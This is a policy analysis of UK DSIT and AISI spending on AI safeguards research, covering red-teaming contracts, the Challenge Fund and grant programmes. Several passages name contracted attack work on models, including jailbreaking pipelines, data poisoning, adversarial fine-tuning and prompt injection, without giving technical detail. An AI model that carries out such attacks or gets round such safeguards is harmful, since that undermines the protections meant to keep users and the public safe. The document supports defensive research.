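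In March 2025 AISI held an event for suppliers in east London. DSIT's *AISI Industry Day* (2025) invited companies with expertise in five areas, including new research on "model safeguards, alignment and control measures". AISI chose who could attend, but attending did not put a company on any approved list. Events like this give a buyer an inexpensive way to check whether a supplier is the only one available.

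### The contracts of 2024

The eight contracts are listed below by date. The values for Trail of Bits and Turing Innovations exclude VAT, as does the original value for Pattern Labs' first contract.

| Dates | Supplier | Purpose | Procedure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed 1 January 2024 | Trail of Bits | Evaluation of AI safety guardrails | Direct award, technical reasons | £255,600 |
| 11 January to 11 April 2024 | Faculty | Multimodal models, a jailbreaking pipeline, "bio data obfuscation" and spear-phishing | Direct award | £1,054,475 |
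| 29 January to 25 March 2024 | Gray Swan | Robust safeguards and measurement of offensive cyber capability | Direct award | £128,770 |
| 1 February to 25 April 2024 | Pattern Labs | Cyber evaluation, safeguards analysis and advice | Direct award, technical reasons | £195,434, amended to £293,151 |
| Signed 12 March 2024 | Turing Innovations | Red teaming with human experts | Direct award, technical reasons | £160,750 |
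| 28 June to 27 October 2024 | Gray Swan | Cyber capability tests and a benchmark of safeguards on AI agents | Call-off | £440,000 |
| 17 September 2024 to 16 June 2025 | Pattern Labs | New attacks, protections against them and test data | Call-off | £459,875 |
| 11 November 2024 to 31 March 2025 | Faculty | Threat models, attack routes and safeguards of closed models | Call-off | £298,630 |

Judging by their titles and descriptions, four of these eight contracts were wholly for attack or safeguards research: those with Trail of Bits and Turing Innovations, the £459,875 one with Pattern Labs and the £298,630 one with Faculty. Together they were worth £1.17 million. The other four, worth £1.92 million, combined safeguards work with measurements of what models can do. DSIT therefore spent between £1.2 million and £3.1 million on safeguards research through the eight contracts.

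The £1,054,475 Faculty contract accounts for more than half of that uncertainty because it covered four topics with no published split between them. Nothing in the notice supports assuming an equal split, which would put about £264,000 into the jailbreaking pipeline. Spear-phishing, the writing of scam messages for a particular victim, sounds like a test of capability. "Bio data obfuscation", which DSIT did not explain, could be a safeguard if it means hiding dangerous biological data from a model.

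DSIT increased the value of two of the direct awards after signing them. In April 2024 it raised Pattern Labs' first contract by exactly 50 per cent, from £195,434 to £293,151, and moved its end date (DSIT, 2024). The procurement regulations then in force capped several kinds of amendment at half the original value, which may explain the size of the increase. The Turing Innovations contract was too small for Find a Tender, the website for larger contracts, until a variation took it over the threshold. DSIT then published a second notice "for transparency purposes". Extensions like these enlarge contracts that no other supplier had a chance to bid for, though they are often sensible, since the work may have gone well and a new supplier would have had to start again.

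The contracts are hard to total because some of the notices contain errors or inconsistencies. The amended Pattern Labs notice gives the old figure in one field and the new figure in another. DSIT listed Gray Swan's second contract under "Grey Swan Security Inc", so a search for the correct spelling misses it, and gave an award date 20 days after the notice was published and two months after the work began. For the Faculty threat modelling, DSIT published two notices on the same day under one tender number. The notice that records the £298,630 award gives a range of £298,000 to £900,000. In the other, DSIT (2024) gave a range of £298,000 to £600,000 and referred to a "supplier(s)". The two notices could record one award or two.

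That threat-modelling contract was probably the most useful of the eight for deciding what to fund next. DSIT sought a partner to map the "attack surfaces, attack vectors, and system safeguards" of selected closed models, meaning where someone could attack, how they could do it and what defences they would meet. AISI needed this before it could judge whether a test resembled a real attack, but it bought the work in November 2024, ten months after it started paying companies to attack models. A funder starting now should buy the threat model first, though AISI's order may have made sense for a new institute that needed results quickly.

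### Inside the £459,875 Pattern Labs contract

Pattern Labs' second safeguards contract has the most detailed public record. PublicTechnology, a trade news site, quoted from the contract, and BidStats' *AI Specific Attacks and Safeguards* (2024) reproduces DSIT's notice under its original title.

Pattern Labs spent the first month working out the details with AISI's safeguards researchers. At the end of that month, it had to present a plan for finding attacks and for continuing to deliver attacks, protections and experiments. DSIT therefore signed the contract before anyone had settled exactly what it was buying. That is reasonable when the subject of the research keeps changing, provided DSIT can reject a bad plan. The public descriptions do not mention such a right.

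For the next five months the company delivered work continuously. Its team met an AISI researcher once a week to report progress and get feedback. AISI could then extend the contract by up to three months, and the dates in the notice cover the full nine months. DSIT did not make clear whether the £459,875 covered six months or nine. That is about £77,000 a month over six months or £51,000 over nine, enough for a small specialist team in either case.

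DSIT listed three kinds of output:

- reports and discussions on new attacks and on "mitigations that defang them";
- code for the attacks and the protections, with experiments to test both;
- datasets of harmful tasks that a model should refuse, such as writing malicious code or inciting violence.

According to the notice, the supplier "may produce" these things. DSIT published no minimum number of attacks and no standard that a protection had to reach. In practice, the weekly meeting probably replaced the detailed specification used in other contracts, so the results depended a good deal on the AISI researcher who attended it. If that person was busy or left, the contract alone might not have been enough to direct the work.

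Pairing attacks with protections is useful because the team that finds a weakness knows best how it works, and its experiments should show whether the proposed fix stops the attack. But a team may judge its own defence too leniently. AISI could guard against that by having its own red team attack each protection before accepting it.

PublicTechnology reported that the attacks would probably include training data poisoning, adversarial fine-tuning and both direct and indirect prompt injection. In direct injection the user types the manipulative instruction, so it overlaps with an ordinary jailbreak, while in indirect injection the instruction is hidden. These four classes of attack are relevant to all three challenges that AISI set out the following March. Each is a large research subject, so six months was only enough time to sample them.

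The target systems included the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama 2. Llama 2 was more than a year old when the work began. A contract like this should probably describe the sort of model it covers and let AISI staff update the list of specific models.

The contract called for attacks "representative of attacks likely to be seen in the real world" and concentrated on those that get a model to help with serious crime: chemical and biological weapons, cybercrime, theft, fraud and election interference. It excluded more common and less severe attacks, such as interrupting a service or stealing users' data. This kept a small team on the most serious harms, but it meant that Pattern Labs would study indirect prompt injection without covering one of its most likely uses, stealing users' data.

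Pattern Labs also advertised that it gave AI labs confidence that nobody was misusing or stealing their work, which suggests that it sold security to the developers whose models it would attack for AISI. Many of the best attackers have such clients, and excluding them all would leave few to hire. A buyer can instead ask each bidder to list its developer clients and give the tests of those clients' models to another contractor.

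This contract is easily confused with another. On the same day, for the same nine months, DSIT (2024) awarded Pattern Labs £459,000 under the heading "Accessible Cyber Attacks". That contract paid for tests of whether models make catastrophic misuse more likely, which is a question about capability, so it does not count as safeguards funding. The two values differ by only £875, so one contract could easily be mistaken for a duplicate of the other. Counting both as safeguards research would overstate the funding by £459,000.

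### A contract to run a fund

The hardest contract to classify is one for £2.3 million with Smarter Society, a small company with a London address. It is titled *AISI Evaluation Sourcing Fund Administration*, according to a copy of the notice on Stotles, a tender-tracking site. AISI wanted to "massively increase" its stock of tests for dangerous capabilities by getting them from outside, and it hired Smarter Society to administer the fund that would pay for them.

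DSIT (2025) said the fund was for external evaluations of what models can do, and added that AISI also researches refusals and jailbreaks. It is unclear whether the fund paid for any of that research. DSIT also did not say whether the £2.3 million included the money for evaluators or only the fee for running the fund. Most of it presumably went to evaluators, because £2.3 million would be a very high fee for just over five months of administration. The notice gives a possible range of £0 to £5.3 million, which would fit a fund whose spending depended on how many good evaluations it received.

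The agreement with Smarter Society is legally a contract, but the company may have run something closer to a grant scheme. The evaluators were much like grant holders if they proposed their own ideas and kept the rights to them, but subcontractors if they built tests to AISI's order. Including the full contract, almost £2.3 million, would raise the upper limit for 2024 from £3.1 million to £5.4 million. Its contribution to safeguards research could be anywhere from nothing to that full amount, so it is better to report the contract separately than to pick a number.

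An intermediary spares AISI from buying 50 small evaluations through 50 separate procurements, which would take staff time it does not have, and a company can pay an individual researcher faster than a ministry can. Smarter Society started work 12 days after bids closed. However, the researchers who receive the money never appear in a government notice. DSIT published nothing on Contracts Finder about this contract until 9 October 2025, almost a year after the award and six months after the work was due to end. A government that uses an intermediary should require it to publish each recipient, topic and amount, with its own fee listed separately.

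### Awards in 2025 and 2026

Some of DSIT's later notices have titles that don't describe the work. One from August 2025 is titled "67,472.48 (ex VAT)", one from September "5000000", and one from October "Justification". Stotles lists Faculty's earlier jailbreaking contract under the title "1054475" and gives the buyer as the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, which the government had abolished in 2023.

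None of the three is for attack or safeguards research. "Justification" refers to the SaferAI review, and "67,472.48 (ex VAT)" is the amount paid to the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to help write guidance for companies that adopt AI. "5000000" refers to a contract with Prolific, which recruits people for online studies. DSIT (2025) wanted participants for about 20 studies of how much AI helps people with a task and another 20 to 40 on how AI affects people.

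The Prolific contract could still support safeguards research. The 20 studies of AI assistance would each use about 200 people for around four hours, or 16,000 hours in total. A trial measuring how long safeguards delay novices would need 2,400 hours, with 120 people working 20 hours each. AISI could also add a group using a safeguarded model to an already planned study. Either option would depend on the contract's terms, but AISI has already bought recruitment, which is one of the slower parts of such a trial.

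The other awards from this period were also for different subjects. Rethink Priorities' contract was for cyber and autonomous capabilities, although DSIT's description of AISI's mission also mentions "potential mitigations". In December 2025 DSIT awarded £348,959 for ways to monitor the risks of using AI in critical national infrastructure (DSIT, 2026). In June 2026 it hired Avella Security to continue providing security and programme support to AISI (DSIT, 2026). It published a transparency notice for that contract six days before the award notice, which gave rivals a little warning. The Find a Tender notices for the early 2024 direct awards appeared on or after the day DSIT signed.

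DSIT may have continued to buy safeguards research after 2024. AISI was openly looking for safeguards suppliers in early 2025. The Smarter Society notice appeared a year late, so notices for contracts from late 2025 and 2026 may not have been published yet. A contract with a number for a title can also be on the website for months before anyone recognises it.

A search for further contracts should cover both Contracts Finder and Find a Tender. DSIT's procurement email address, which appears on many of the notices, is a more dependable search term than contract titles, as are suppliers' names if likely misspellings are included. Filtering by category is less reliable, because DSIT filed similar work under IT services, research services and experimental development. It listed the first Faculty and Gray Swan contracts as "Works", a type meant for construction.

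### Tracing the results

Little of the contractors' work can be publicly identified. The most likely example is AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents will carry out harmful tasks and whether a jailbreak makes them more likely to do so. Researchers from Gray Swan and AISI, among others, published it in October 2024. Gray Swan's £440,000 contract, which ended that month, called for "a suite of benchmark scenarios" to measure how easily an attacker could get past the safeguards of agents, which DSIT defined as language models with access to outside functions.

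The supplier, subject and date make it plausible that the contract paid for AgentHarm, but neither party has confirmed this. DSIT did not name AgentHarm in the notice and released the contract documents only in redacted form. The contract may have paid for AgentHarm, a private set of tests with a similar purpose, or both.

AISI's first published safeguards results raise the same problem. They came out in May 2024, within weeks of the end of the first Faculty, Gray Swan and Pattern Labs contracts. AISI credited its own researchers with writing the attacks. Contractors could have supplied questions, code or advice, but the contract notices do not link their work to the published tests. DSIT could easily solve this in future contracts by requiring any resulting paper, dataset or software to carry the contract's reference number.

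DSIT's order form with Trail of Bits, *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)*, is even more heavily redacted. It shows that the company had to send weekly reports and attend weekly meetings, and that it would be paid at the end of each month. DSIT blacked out the subject, dates and charges under the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for commercial interests, and staff names under its exemption for personal data.

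Without those details, nobody can be sure that the form belongs to the £255,600 guardrails contract. There is some reason to doubt it, because the form is for a call-off from the AI supplier list, whereas DSIT recorded the guardrails contract as a direct award for technical reasons. Either Trail of Bits had two contracts or DSIT used the list's paperwork for a purchase outside it.

Working attacks should certainly be kept secret, and a company's daily rates may deserve protection too. There seems to be less reason to withhold a contract's subject and dates. DSIT made public which classes of attack Pattern Labs would study, which models it would target and which harms it would leave out. This gave attackers nothing they could use, and it let outsiders see that the contract did not cover the theft of users' data.

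## Running an open grant call: the AISI Challenge Fund

AISI opened its Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025 with £5 million for outside research. Unlike a contract, an open call could bring in ideas that nobody at the institute had thought of. AISI apparently planned to accept applications for more than a year, but it closed the fund after five months. It does not appear to have published a list of the projects it funded.

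### How far £5 million goes

DSIT's press release, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, offered up to £200,000 per project as part of a "£5 million programme". The smallest grant was £50,000, so the fund could support between 25 and 100 projects if the whole £5 million was for grants, which DSIT did not make clear.

UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* lists the four subjects the money had to cover, taken from AISI's guide to the fund: control, alignment, societal resilience and safeguards against misuse. DSIT announced no split between them. An even split would give each subject £1.25 million, enough for six full-size grants and one of the smallest, at £50,000.

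Six grants would pay for one team on each of the six pieces of safeguards research suggested by AISI's tests, with almost nothing left for a second team on any of them. That is few teams for research that often fails. If only one team tries to make a safeguard survive retraining and fails, the funder cannot tell whether the problem was the idea or the team. The even split is only an illustration. AISI could have spent anything from nothing to £5 million on safeguards, and it may not have awarded the full sum before the fund closed.

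The maximum grant of £200,000 is modest next to AISI's contracts. It would last between two and a half and four months at the monthly cost of Pattern Labs' £459,875 contract. University researchers cost less. If one costs £100,000 a year including overheads, the maximum grant would pay for two people for a year, and the minimum for one person for six months. Six months is probably long enough to test an idea on an existing open-weight model, but too short to recruit someone, build a defence and have a separate team attack it. AISI said it might also provide computing or further funding in some cases, which would matter most to a team that must retrain models many times.

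### What AISI wanted under safeguards

AISI set out its interests in a priority-areas document, which it revised about three months after the launch. A blog post from the month of the launch is a good guide to the thinking behind the first version. In it, AISI described its three safeguards challenges: hosted models, third-party attacks and open-weight models. It also mentioned the fund. AISI wanted research to "understand, evaluate, and improve" safeguards, so a proposal could measure a defence instead of building one. The technology trade association techUK (2025) likewise described the fund as supporting research on how to test how well AI systems resist misuse. However, applicants had to follow the priority-areas document, which may have been more specific than the blog post.

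The three challenges cover most of the field. A study of how fraudsters get help from a chatbot would fit, as would a new way of filtering training data. A call this broad brings in unexpected ideas, but it gives applicants little help in choosing a problem, and reviewers have to compare proposals that have almost nothing in common. A funder can keep the call broad and still name the results it lacks. After its first safeguards tests in May 2024, for example, AISI wanted better measures of how likely users were to find and use a given attack. Researchers could design a project around that need much more easily than around "hosted models".

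The AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*, published about three months after the launch, said that the institute had aligned the priority areas more closely with its research agenda. It did not list any safeguards topics added or dropped, so it is unclear how much the revision changed. Closer alignment makes AISI's testers more likely to use the results. But it also steers outside researchers towards what the institute already thinks is important, and an open call is partly meant to reach people who think otherwise. AISI partly avoided this problem by continuing to welcome proposals outside the priority areas.

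AISI revised the priorities while the call was open, which was awkward for early applicants. Anyone who applied in March had written for the first version, and AISI did not say in its update which version it would use to judge their applications, though it did invite people to apply again.

### Who could apply

Researchers at universities and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world could apply, subject to background checks, according to the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* (2025), the fund's entry on the government's grants website. Opening the fund to foreign researchers made sense because three of the five suppliers in AISI's 2024 safeguards contracts were American. A published defence is just as useful to Britain wherever it was developed, even though some British public money would pay foreign salaries. The main drawback is the staff time needed to check unfamiliar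 organisations abroad.

Companies were not eligible to apply, which ruled out Faculty, Gray Swan, Pattern Labs and Trail of Bits. AISI could still hire them by contract, so the exclusion mattered little when it already knew what work it wanted. It mattered more for small companies with ideas AISI had not thought of, and for skilled jailbreakers with no employer, who would have needed a university or charity to take them on.

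DSIT's notice on Contracts Finder (2025) marked the fund as suitable for small and medium-sized enterprises and unsuitable for voluntary, community and social enterprises, which is roughly the reverse of the actual eligibility rules. A small charity that read only the notice might not have applied.

The requirement that the research would not happen without the grant is hard to check. Nobody can observe what a university would have done otherwise, and every applicant has a reason to say it would not have done the research. A funder can at least ask what other money the team has applied for and which parts of the project it would drop if it got half the amount.

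### From a short proposal to a decision

AISI made the process much faster within a few months. The terms at launch come from the fund's entry on the grants website, and the later terms come from AISI's grants page.

| Step | Terms at launch | Terms by June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting | Within 12 weeks of the application | Within 2 to 4 weeks |
| Work on the full application | Agreed case by case | Typically 2 weeks |
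| Funding decision | Within 12 weeks of the full application | Within 4 weeks |
| Start of the project | Within 4 weeks of signing the grant agreement | First meeting within 2 weeks of signing |
| Payment | After AISI approves the final report, with part payments in some cases | Monthly in arrears, against milestones |

Applicants first submitted a statement of eligibility and an expression of interest, which included a short explanation of the budget. AISI then invited the most promising applicants to submit a full application. This saves unsuccessful teams several weeks of work and reduces the time reviewers spend reading. If a full application takes five hours to read and discuss, a hundred of them would occupy one person for about three months. But a short form gives reviewers little to judge besides the applicant's reputation, so they may favour people whose work they already know. One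 remedy is to have someone else check eligibility, so that reviewers can score the idea before they see who proposed it.

Shortlisted applicants worked with a research sponsor at AISI to improve their proposals. A sponsor can warn a team that its planned attack no longer works on current models, or explain that AISI's testers need to know how long an attack took as well as how often it succeeded. This help makes it more likely that AISI can use the results.

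It also lets a government employee influence an academic's research question before the academic has any money, when it is hardest to say no. Suppose a team wants to show that a developer's monitor works poorly outside biology. A sponsor who needs that developer's cooperation next month might suggest studying an open-weight model instead. That could be good advice, since the team would no longer need the developer's permission, but an outsider could not tell whether the sponsor meant to help the team or to avoid upsetting the developer. A funder can reduce the risk by keeping the expression of interest on file with the final application and asking the team to record and explain any major change.

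Sponsors may also become attached to proposals they helped write. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), AISI kept sponsors off the final assessment panel for the Alignment Project, a later grant programme, to avoid "advocacy bias". There is no such rule on the Challenge Fund's grants page, though AISI may have followed one anyway. A new fund should keep sponsors off its final panel from the start.

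The biggest weakness of the original terms was how slow the process could be. AISI could take 12 weeks to shortlist applicants and another 12 to make a final decision. Applicants would typically spend two weeks in between working on the full application with a sponsor, so the process could last 26 weeks, and someone who applied on launch day might have waited until September. DSIT had promised in its press release that AISI would announce successful projects within 12 weeks. The revised targets add up to ten weeks at most, if the work with the sponsor takes the typical two.

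The 16 weeks saved matter a great deal in this field. The two systems in AISI's comparison of jailbreaking times came out only six months apart, so a team that proposed an attack on the first and then waited 26 weeks would have started work at about the time the second, much better defended one came out. Ten weeks is also similar to the time AISI's call-off contracts took to start.

Fast decisions also have drawbacks. A university finance office may need more than two weeks to approve a budget, and a trial with human volunteers also needs ethical approval. Four weeks leaves little time to find outside reviewers who understand the subject and have no stake in the result. The figures are only targets, and AISI may have taken longer.

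### Paying the researchers

Under the original terms, AISI would normally pay only after the research was over and it had approved a final evaluation report. This protected public money, because AISI would not pay a team that delivered nothing, but it also meant that the team had to finance the whole project itself. A large university can do that, but a charity with three employees probably cannot find £200,000 and wait a year to be repaid.

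Making the whole payment depend on one approval can also distort the research. A team whose defence has failed will find it harder to say so if it thinks AISI might withhold £200,000.

AISI switched to monthly payments in arrears after hearing from applicants, and said the change would help smaller organisations in particular. For a £200,000 project with even spending over 12 months, each claim would be about £16,700. If AISI took a month to check and pay each claim, it would owe the team at most about £33,000.

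Monthly payment means more work for AISI. It would have to check 300 claims a year for 25 projects, or 1,200 for 100. A fund that gives many small grants therefore spends far more of its time on paperwork. A sensible compromise would be to pay universities every three months and charities every month.

Payment also depends on milestones, so their wording can affect the results. "Test the defence against five automated attacks and report the results" is a good milestone because the team can meet it whether or not the defence holds. "Show that the defence stops 90 per cent of attacks" gives the team a reason to choose weak attacks.

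AISI's update also added guidance on which costs the fund would cover, because applicants had often found budgeting confusing. The guidance was mainly for people writing full applications, but AISI suggested that others could use it for their first budget explanation. It would have been more useful at the launch, before over a hundred applicants had budgeted without it.

### When and why the fund closed

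The official closing date was 1 August 2025, but this was probably not the original one. DSIT published the first notice on 5 March 2025. TenderBase's *AISI Challenge Fund Grant* (2025), a copy made ten days later by a tender-tracking site, gives a deadline of 31 March 2026. This copy is a weak source because it includes contact details for an unrelated buyer in Liverpool, but two other pieces of evidence support its date. Intelapp's *AISI Challenge Fund Grant*, a copy from around August 2025, shows a deadline seven months away. DSIT's own notice still gives a contract start date of 1 April 2026, the day after TenderBase's deadline.

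DSIT published a second notice for the fund on 3 July (Contracts Finder, 2025). The notice's data file, Contracts Finder's *AISI Challenge Fund Grant* (2025), shows that the notice included the 1 August deadline when it was first published. DSIT had therefore decided by early July to close the fund on 1 August, about eight months early if TenderBase's date is right. The notice gave applicants 29 days to finish.

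DSIT edited both notices on 27 October, which may be when it corrected the date in the March one. Intelapp's listing does not prove that the official March notice was still wrong in August, because Intelapp might not have updated its copy. A researcher who relied on Intelapp would still have expected to have until spring.

DSIT gave no reason for the closure in either notice. The fund may have run short of money. By June AISI had received more than a hundred applications, which would have totalled more than £5 million even at the minimum grant. At an average of £125,000, the middle of the range, a hundred would have totalled £12.5 million. AISI may also have run short of staff, since each shortlisted team needed a sponsor who had other work to do.

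Another possible reason is that AISI was moving to a new programme. It opened the Alignment Project on 30 July, two days before the Challenge Fund closed, and encouraged unsuccessful Challenge Fund applicants to apply there. AISI described the new programme's scope as alignment and control, which could explain why it stopped taking Challenge Fund applications on those two subjects, but not why it stopped taking them on safeguards. A new idea for stopping jailbreaks would have been hard to fit into a programme about alignment. A shortage of money or staff therefore better explains why the whole fund closed, although no direct evidence confirms it.

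The early closure shows a weakness of rolling calls, in which a funder considers each application as it arrives. The first good proposals may use up the money before better ones arrive, and applicants don't know how much is left. But researchers can apply as soon as they have an idea, which suits a field where new attacks appear every month. Fixed rounds let reviewers compare proposals side by side but make some teams wait. A funder could combine the two by taking applications all year, setting aside part of the budget for each quarter, and publishing the balance.

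### Looking for the awards

No full list of Challenge Fund awards appears to be public. AISI's grants page, its update for applicants, the entry on the government's grants website and the two Contracts Finder notices name no recipients and give no sums or findings for individual projects. They therefore do not identify any safeguards project that the fund paid for.

AISI may have made awards that these sources don't show. The grants page and the website entry describe the fund while it was still open, so they wouldn't list results. The Contracts Finder notices are slightly more informative, because DSIT edited them almost three months after the deadline and they still show the fund as closed, with no winners. But the site's standard wording for a closed notice covers both a department that is still considering applicants and one that received no suitable offers. DSIT may also have seen no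 need to report grants on a website meant for contracts.

AISI has been more open about its systemic safety grants, publishing the researchers, institutions and titles of the 20 projects. A similar list for the Challenge Fund, with the amount and subject of each grant, would fit on a page or two.

Without such a list, the awards have to be traced through other records. DSIT's spending data may omit most of them, because government departments routinely publish only payments above £25,000. AISI first planned to pay each grant in one sum at the end of the project, which would have exceeded that threshold even for the smallest grant. It switched to monthly payments to help small organisations. With equal monthly payments, a £200,000 grant falls below the threshold if the project lasts longer than eight months. AISI probably did not consider that the change would also make the grants harder to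 find.

A government grants register could be more complete, since it can list whole awards instead of single payments. Such registers usually come out after the end of the financial year, so a grant from late 2025 would take some time to appear. University announcements are quicker but often leave out the amount. Searching them for both "AI Safety Institute" and "AI Security Institute" helps, because some people kept using the old name.

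Acknowledgements in research papers are the best way to connect a grant with its findings, if they name the Challenge Fund or give a grant number. An acknowledgement that only thanks AISI could refer to advice from its staff, the use of its computers or a different grant. Papers also take a long time to appear. A one-year project that began in late 2025 would finish in late 2026, and its main results might not come out until 2027.

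## The UK's systemic safety, alignment and AI security grants

AISI has named the winners of its Systemic Safety Grants. Judging by the project titles, three of the 20 come close to research on attacks or safeguards. Two other British programmes have more money. The Alignment Project has raised £27 million from governments, companies and philanthropists for research on AI systems that act against people's intentions. The Laboratory for AI Security Research started with £8.2 million and deals with threats to national security. Some of their research may make models harder to misuse, but there appears to be no public figure for how much of their funding goes to such work.

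### What systemic safety means

The UK AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, an FAQ for applicants, defines systemic safety as trying to protect societies and their key infrastructure from the risks of deploying AI. Model safety means making the models themselves safer, for example by testing their harmful capabilities and building technical protections.

Training a chatbot to refuse to write scam texts that claim to be from a parcel company improves model safety. A bank that delays a customer's first payment to an unfamiliar account improves systemic safety, and the delay works whichever model wrote the text, including an open-weight model whose safeguards somebody has removed.

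According to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (May 2024), the institute set up the programme because the danger from AI models also depends on the systems and infrastructure around them. Until then, it had concentrated on how models could be misused or cause harm by accident. It also wanted research under way before developers released more advanced models.

The two kinds of research need different evidence. A red team can report how many hours it took to jailbreak a model, but a study of the bank's delay has to show that customers lost less money, which takes longer and depends on many things besides AI. AISI asked applicants to look two to five years ahead and to study where society was vulnerable, gather new data or test ways to make society more resilient. Misuse was in scope because one aim was to help people monitor and anticipate it, but applicants did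 not have to work on a model's safeguards.

### The £8.5 million and the missing second phase

Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, announced the programme at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research* reported funding of up to £8.5 million.

Applications opened on 15 October 2024 for a first phase worth £4 million, with about 20 grants of up to £200,000 each. That left at least £4.5 million, which the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* said would follow "in due course", as later phases opened.

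AISI does not appear to have offered that £4.5 million under the programme's name. A version of its grants page from about June 2025 listed the 20 projects as under way, with no mention of a second phase. In August 2025 AISI still called the first round "Phase 1" but encouraged that round's unsuccessful applicants to apply to the Alignment Project.

Some delay was to be expected because AISI had planned to use the results of the first phase to decide what to fund in the second, and the first projects were to last 12 months. A second call based on those results could hardly have opened before 2026. The government may also have spent the remaining money elsewhere, possibly through the Challenge Fund, which also covered societal resilience, but this is only a guess based on the dates and sums.

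The gap matters because one of AISI's main criteria for the first phase's success was whether it identified promising directions for the larger grants of the second. A researcher who spent a year on a proof of concept, expecting to compete for a larger grant, may have had to stop there. A funder unsure of later money should design each small grant so that its results are useful even if no larger one follows.

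### Who chose the 20 projects

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 300 applications from universities, businesses and non-profit organisations. Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the assessment. According to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 150 outside reviewers cut the applications to 82, which an expert panel then assessed. Siân John, chief technology officer of the cyber security company NCC Group, chaired the panel. AISI made the final selection from the panel's recommendations.

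About one application in 15 succeeded. The first-stage reviewers came from outside both AISI and the research funders, so AISI's preferences had little effect until the end. This probably helped applicants AISI did not know, which fit its stated aim of funding groups it had overlooked. But AISI's staff might never have seen a proposal that would have been valuable to its testers.

AISI also reserved the right to choose part of the shortlist at random. Reviewers can usually pick out the best and worst proposals, but they often disagree about the middle, where a lottery is quicker and removes any advantage from a famous name. AISI did not say in its announcement whether it used a lottery or whether it followed the panel's ranking, so it is unclear how much its final say affected the result.

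The eligibility rules were nearly the reverse of the Challenge Fund's. Businesses could lead a project, but the lead had to be in the UK, and no more than 30 per cent of a grant could go to partners abroad. The winners included the health technology company Newton's Tree and the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

### How close the projects come to safeguards research

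Fourteen of the 20 projects do not appear to involve an attacker. They study topics such as how AI changes workers' skills, how hospitals should oversee language models, how investigators can learn from accidents, and whether AI agents compete or collude when they interact. This is to be expected from a programme about society and infrastructure.

The other six are listed below. The classification is based mainly on their titles and AISI's short descriptions, so the research itself may have had a different focus.

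| Project | Lead organisation | Possible attacker | Closeness to safeguards research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of operating-system agents | University of Oxford | Someone who plants instructions for the agent | Borderline, probably counts |
| C3Infer, confidential inference | Imperial College London | An intruder or dishonest operator of the computers | Borderline |
| PRIV-LOC, geolocation from images | University of Southampton | A user who wants to find someone | Borderline, probably counts |
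| Disinformation during security incidents | The Alan Turing Institute | Someone who wants to cause disorder | Protects society from misuse |
| AI agents for information veracity | University of Oxford | Anyone who spreads falsehoods | Protects society from misuse |
| WearAI, smart wearable devices | University of Glasgow | A wearer who records or identifies others | Protects society from misuse |

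An operating-system agent uses a computer much as a person does, by opening files, clicking buttons and typing. Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi at Oxford proposed work on the evaluation and "certification" of these agents. A thorough evaluation would probably include prompt injection.

Certification in machine learning often means a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can change what a system does. For a program that recognises pictures, the limit might be a maximum change to each pixel. Unlike red teaming, the proof covers attacks that nobody has tried. A sensible limit is much harder to state for an agent that reads ordinary web pages, because an attacker can write anything on them. The Oxford project is plainly safeguards research if its team means this kind of proof, but its connection to safeguards is weaker if the team means an inspection scheme like those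 for electrical goods.

In confidential inference, a trained model answers requests without the people who operate the computers being able to read the data passing through them. C3Infer, led by Marios Kogias and Hamed Haddadi, would use this to protect users from an intruder or a dishonest cloud company. The same methods might also protect a developer's model parameters from thieves, who could otherwise remove the safeguards in private. But confidential inference could also make misuse easier, because a developer that cannot read a conversation cannot check it for requests about weapons unless the monitor runs inside the protected part of the system.

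PRIV-LOC is the clearest example of a project on misuse. Some vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, can work out where someone took a photograph, and a stalker could use such a model to find a victim's home. The project aimed to assess and reduce that risk. AISI described the intended solutions as "sociotechnical", so some may not be safeguards on a model. For example, a phone could blur street signs before its owner posts a picture.

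If all three projects count as safeguards research, the programme put at most £600,000 into it, or 15 per cent of the first phase's funding. If only PRIV-LOC counts, the maximum is £200,000.

AISI announced the grants before the research was done, so its list of grants has no findings. The results should be fairly easy to trace, because the terms required grant holders to make every reasonable effort to share what they learned with the public. Grant holders also had to release any software under an open-source licence, unless they agreed otherwise in writing with the research funders. Open release is a good default for defences but would be a bad one for a program that finds people's homes from their photographs, so a funder should agree on any exception before a team researching attacks starts work.

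### The Alignment Project

AISI opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from several funders, already a large sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such research (and of Transformer), had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

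The project concerns AI systems that cause harm on their own. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* covers how to design systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, and how to prevent such actions when a system does attempt them. Researchers usually call the first problem alignment and the second control.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The 60 winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If the full £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average was £450,000, more than twice the largest Challenge Fund grant. The average in cash may have been lower, since the programme also offered computing,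 worth up to £5 million according to a launch announcement quoted in Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025).

| | Systemic Safety Grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 | 101 |
| Funded | 20 | 60 |
| Who assessed applications for the shortlist | Over 150 outside reviewers | AISI's research sponsors |
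| Who assessed the shortlist | Expert panel | Expert reviewers and a moderation board |
| Who decided | AISI | A selection board |

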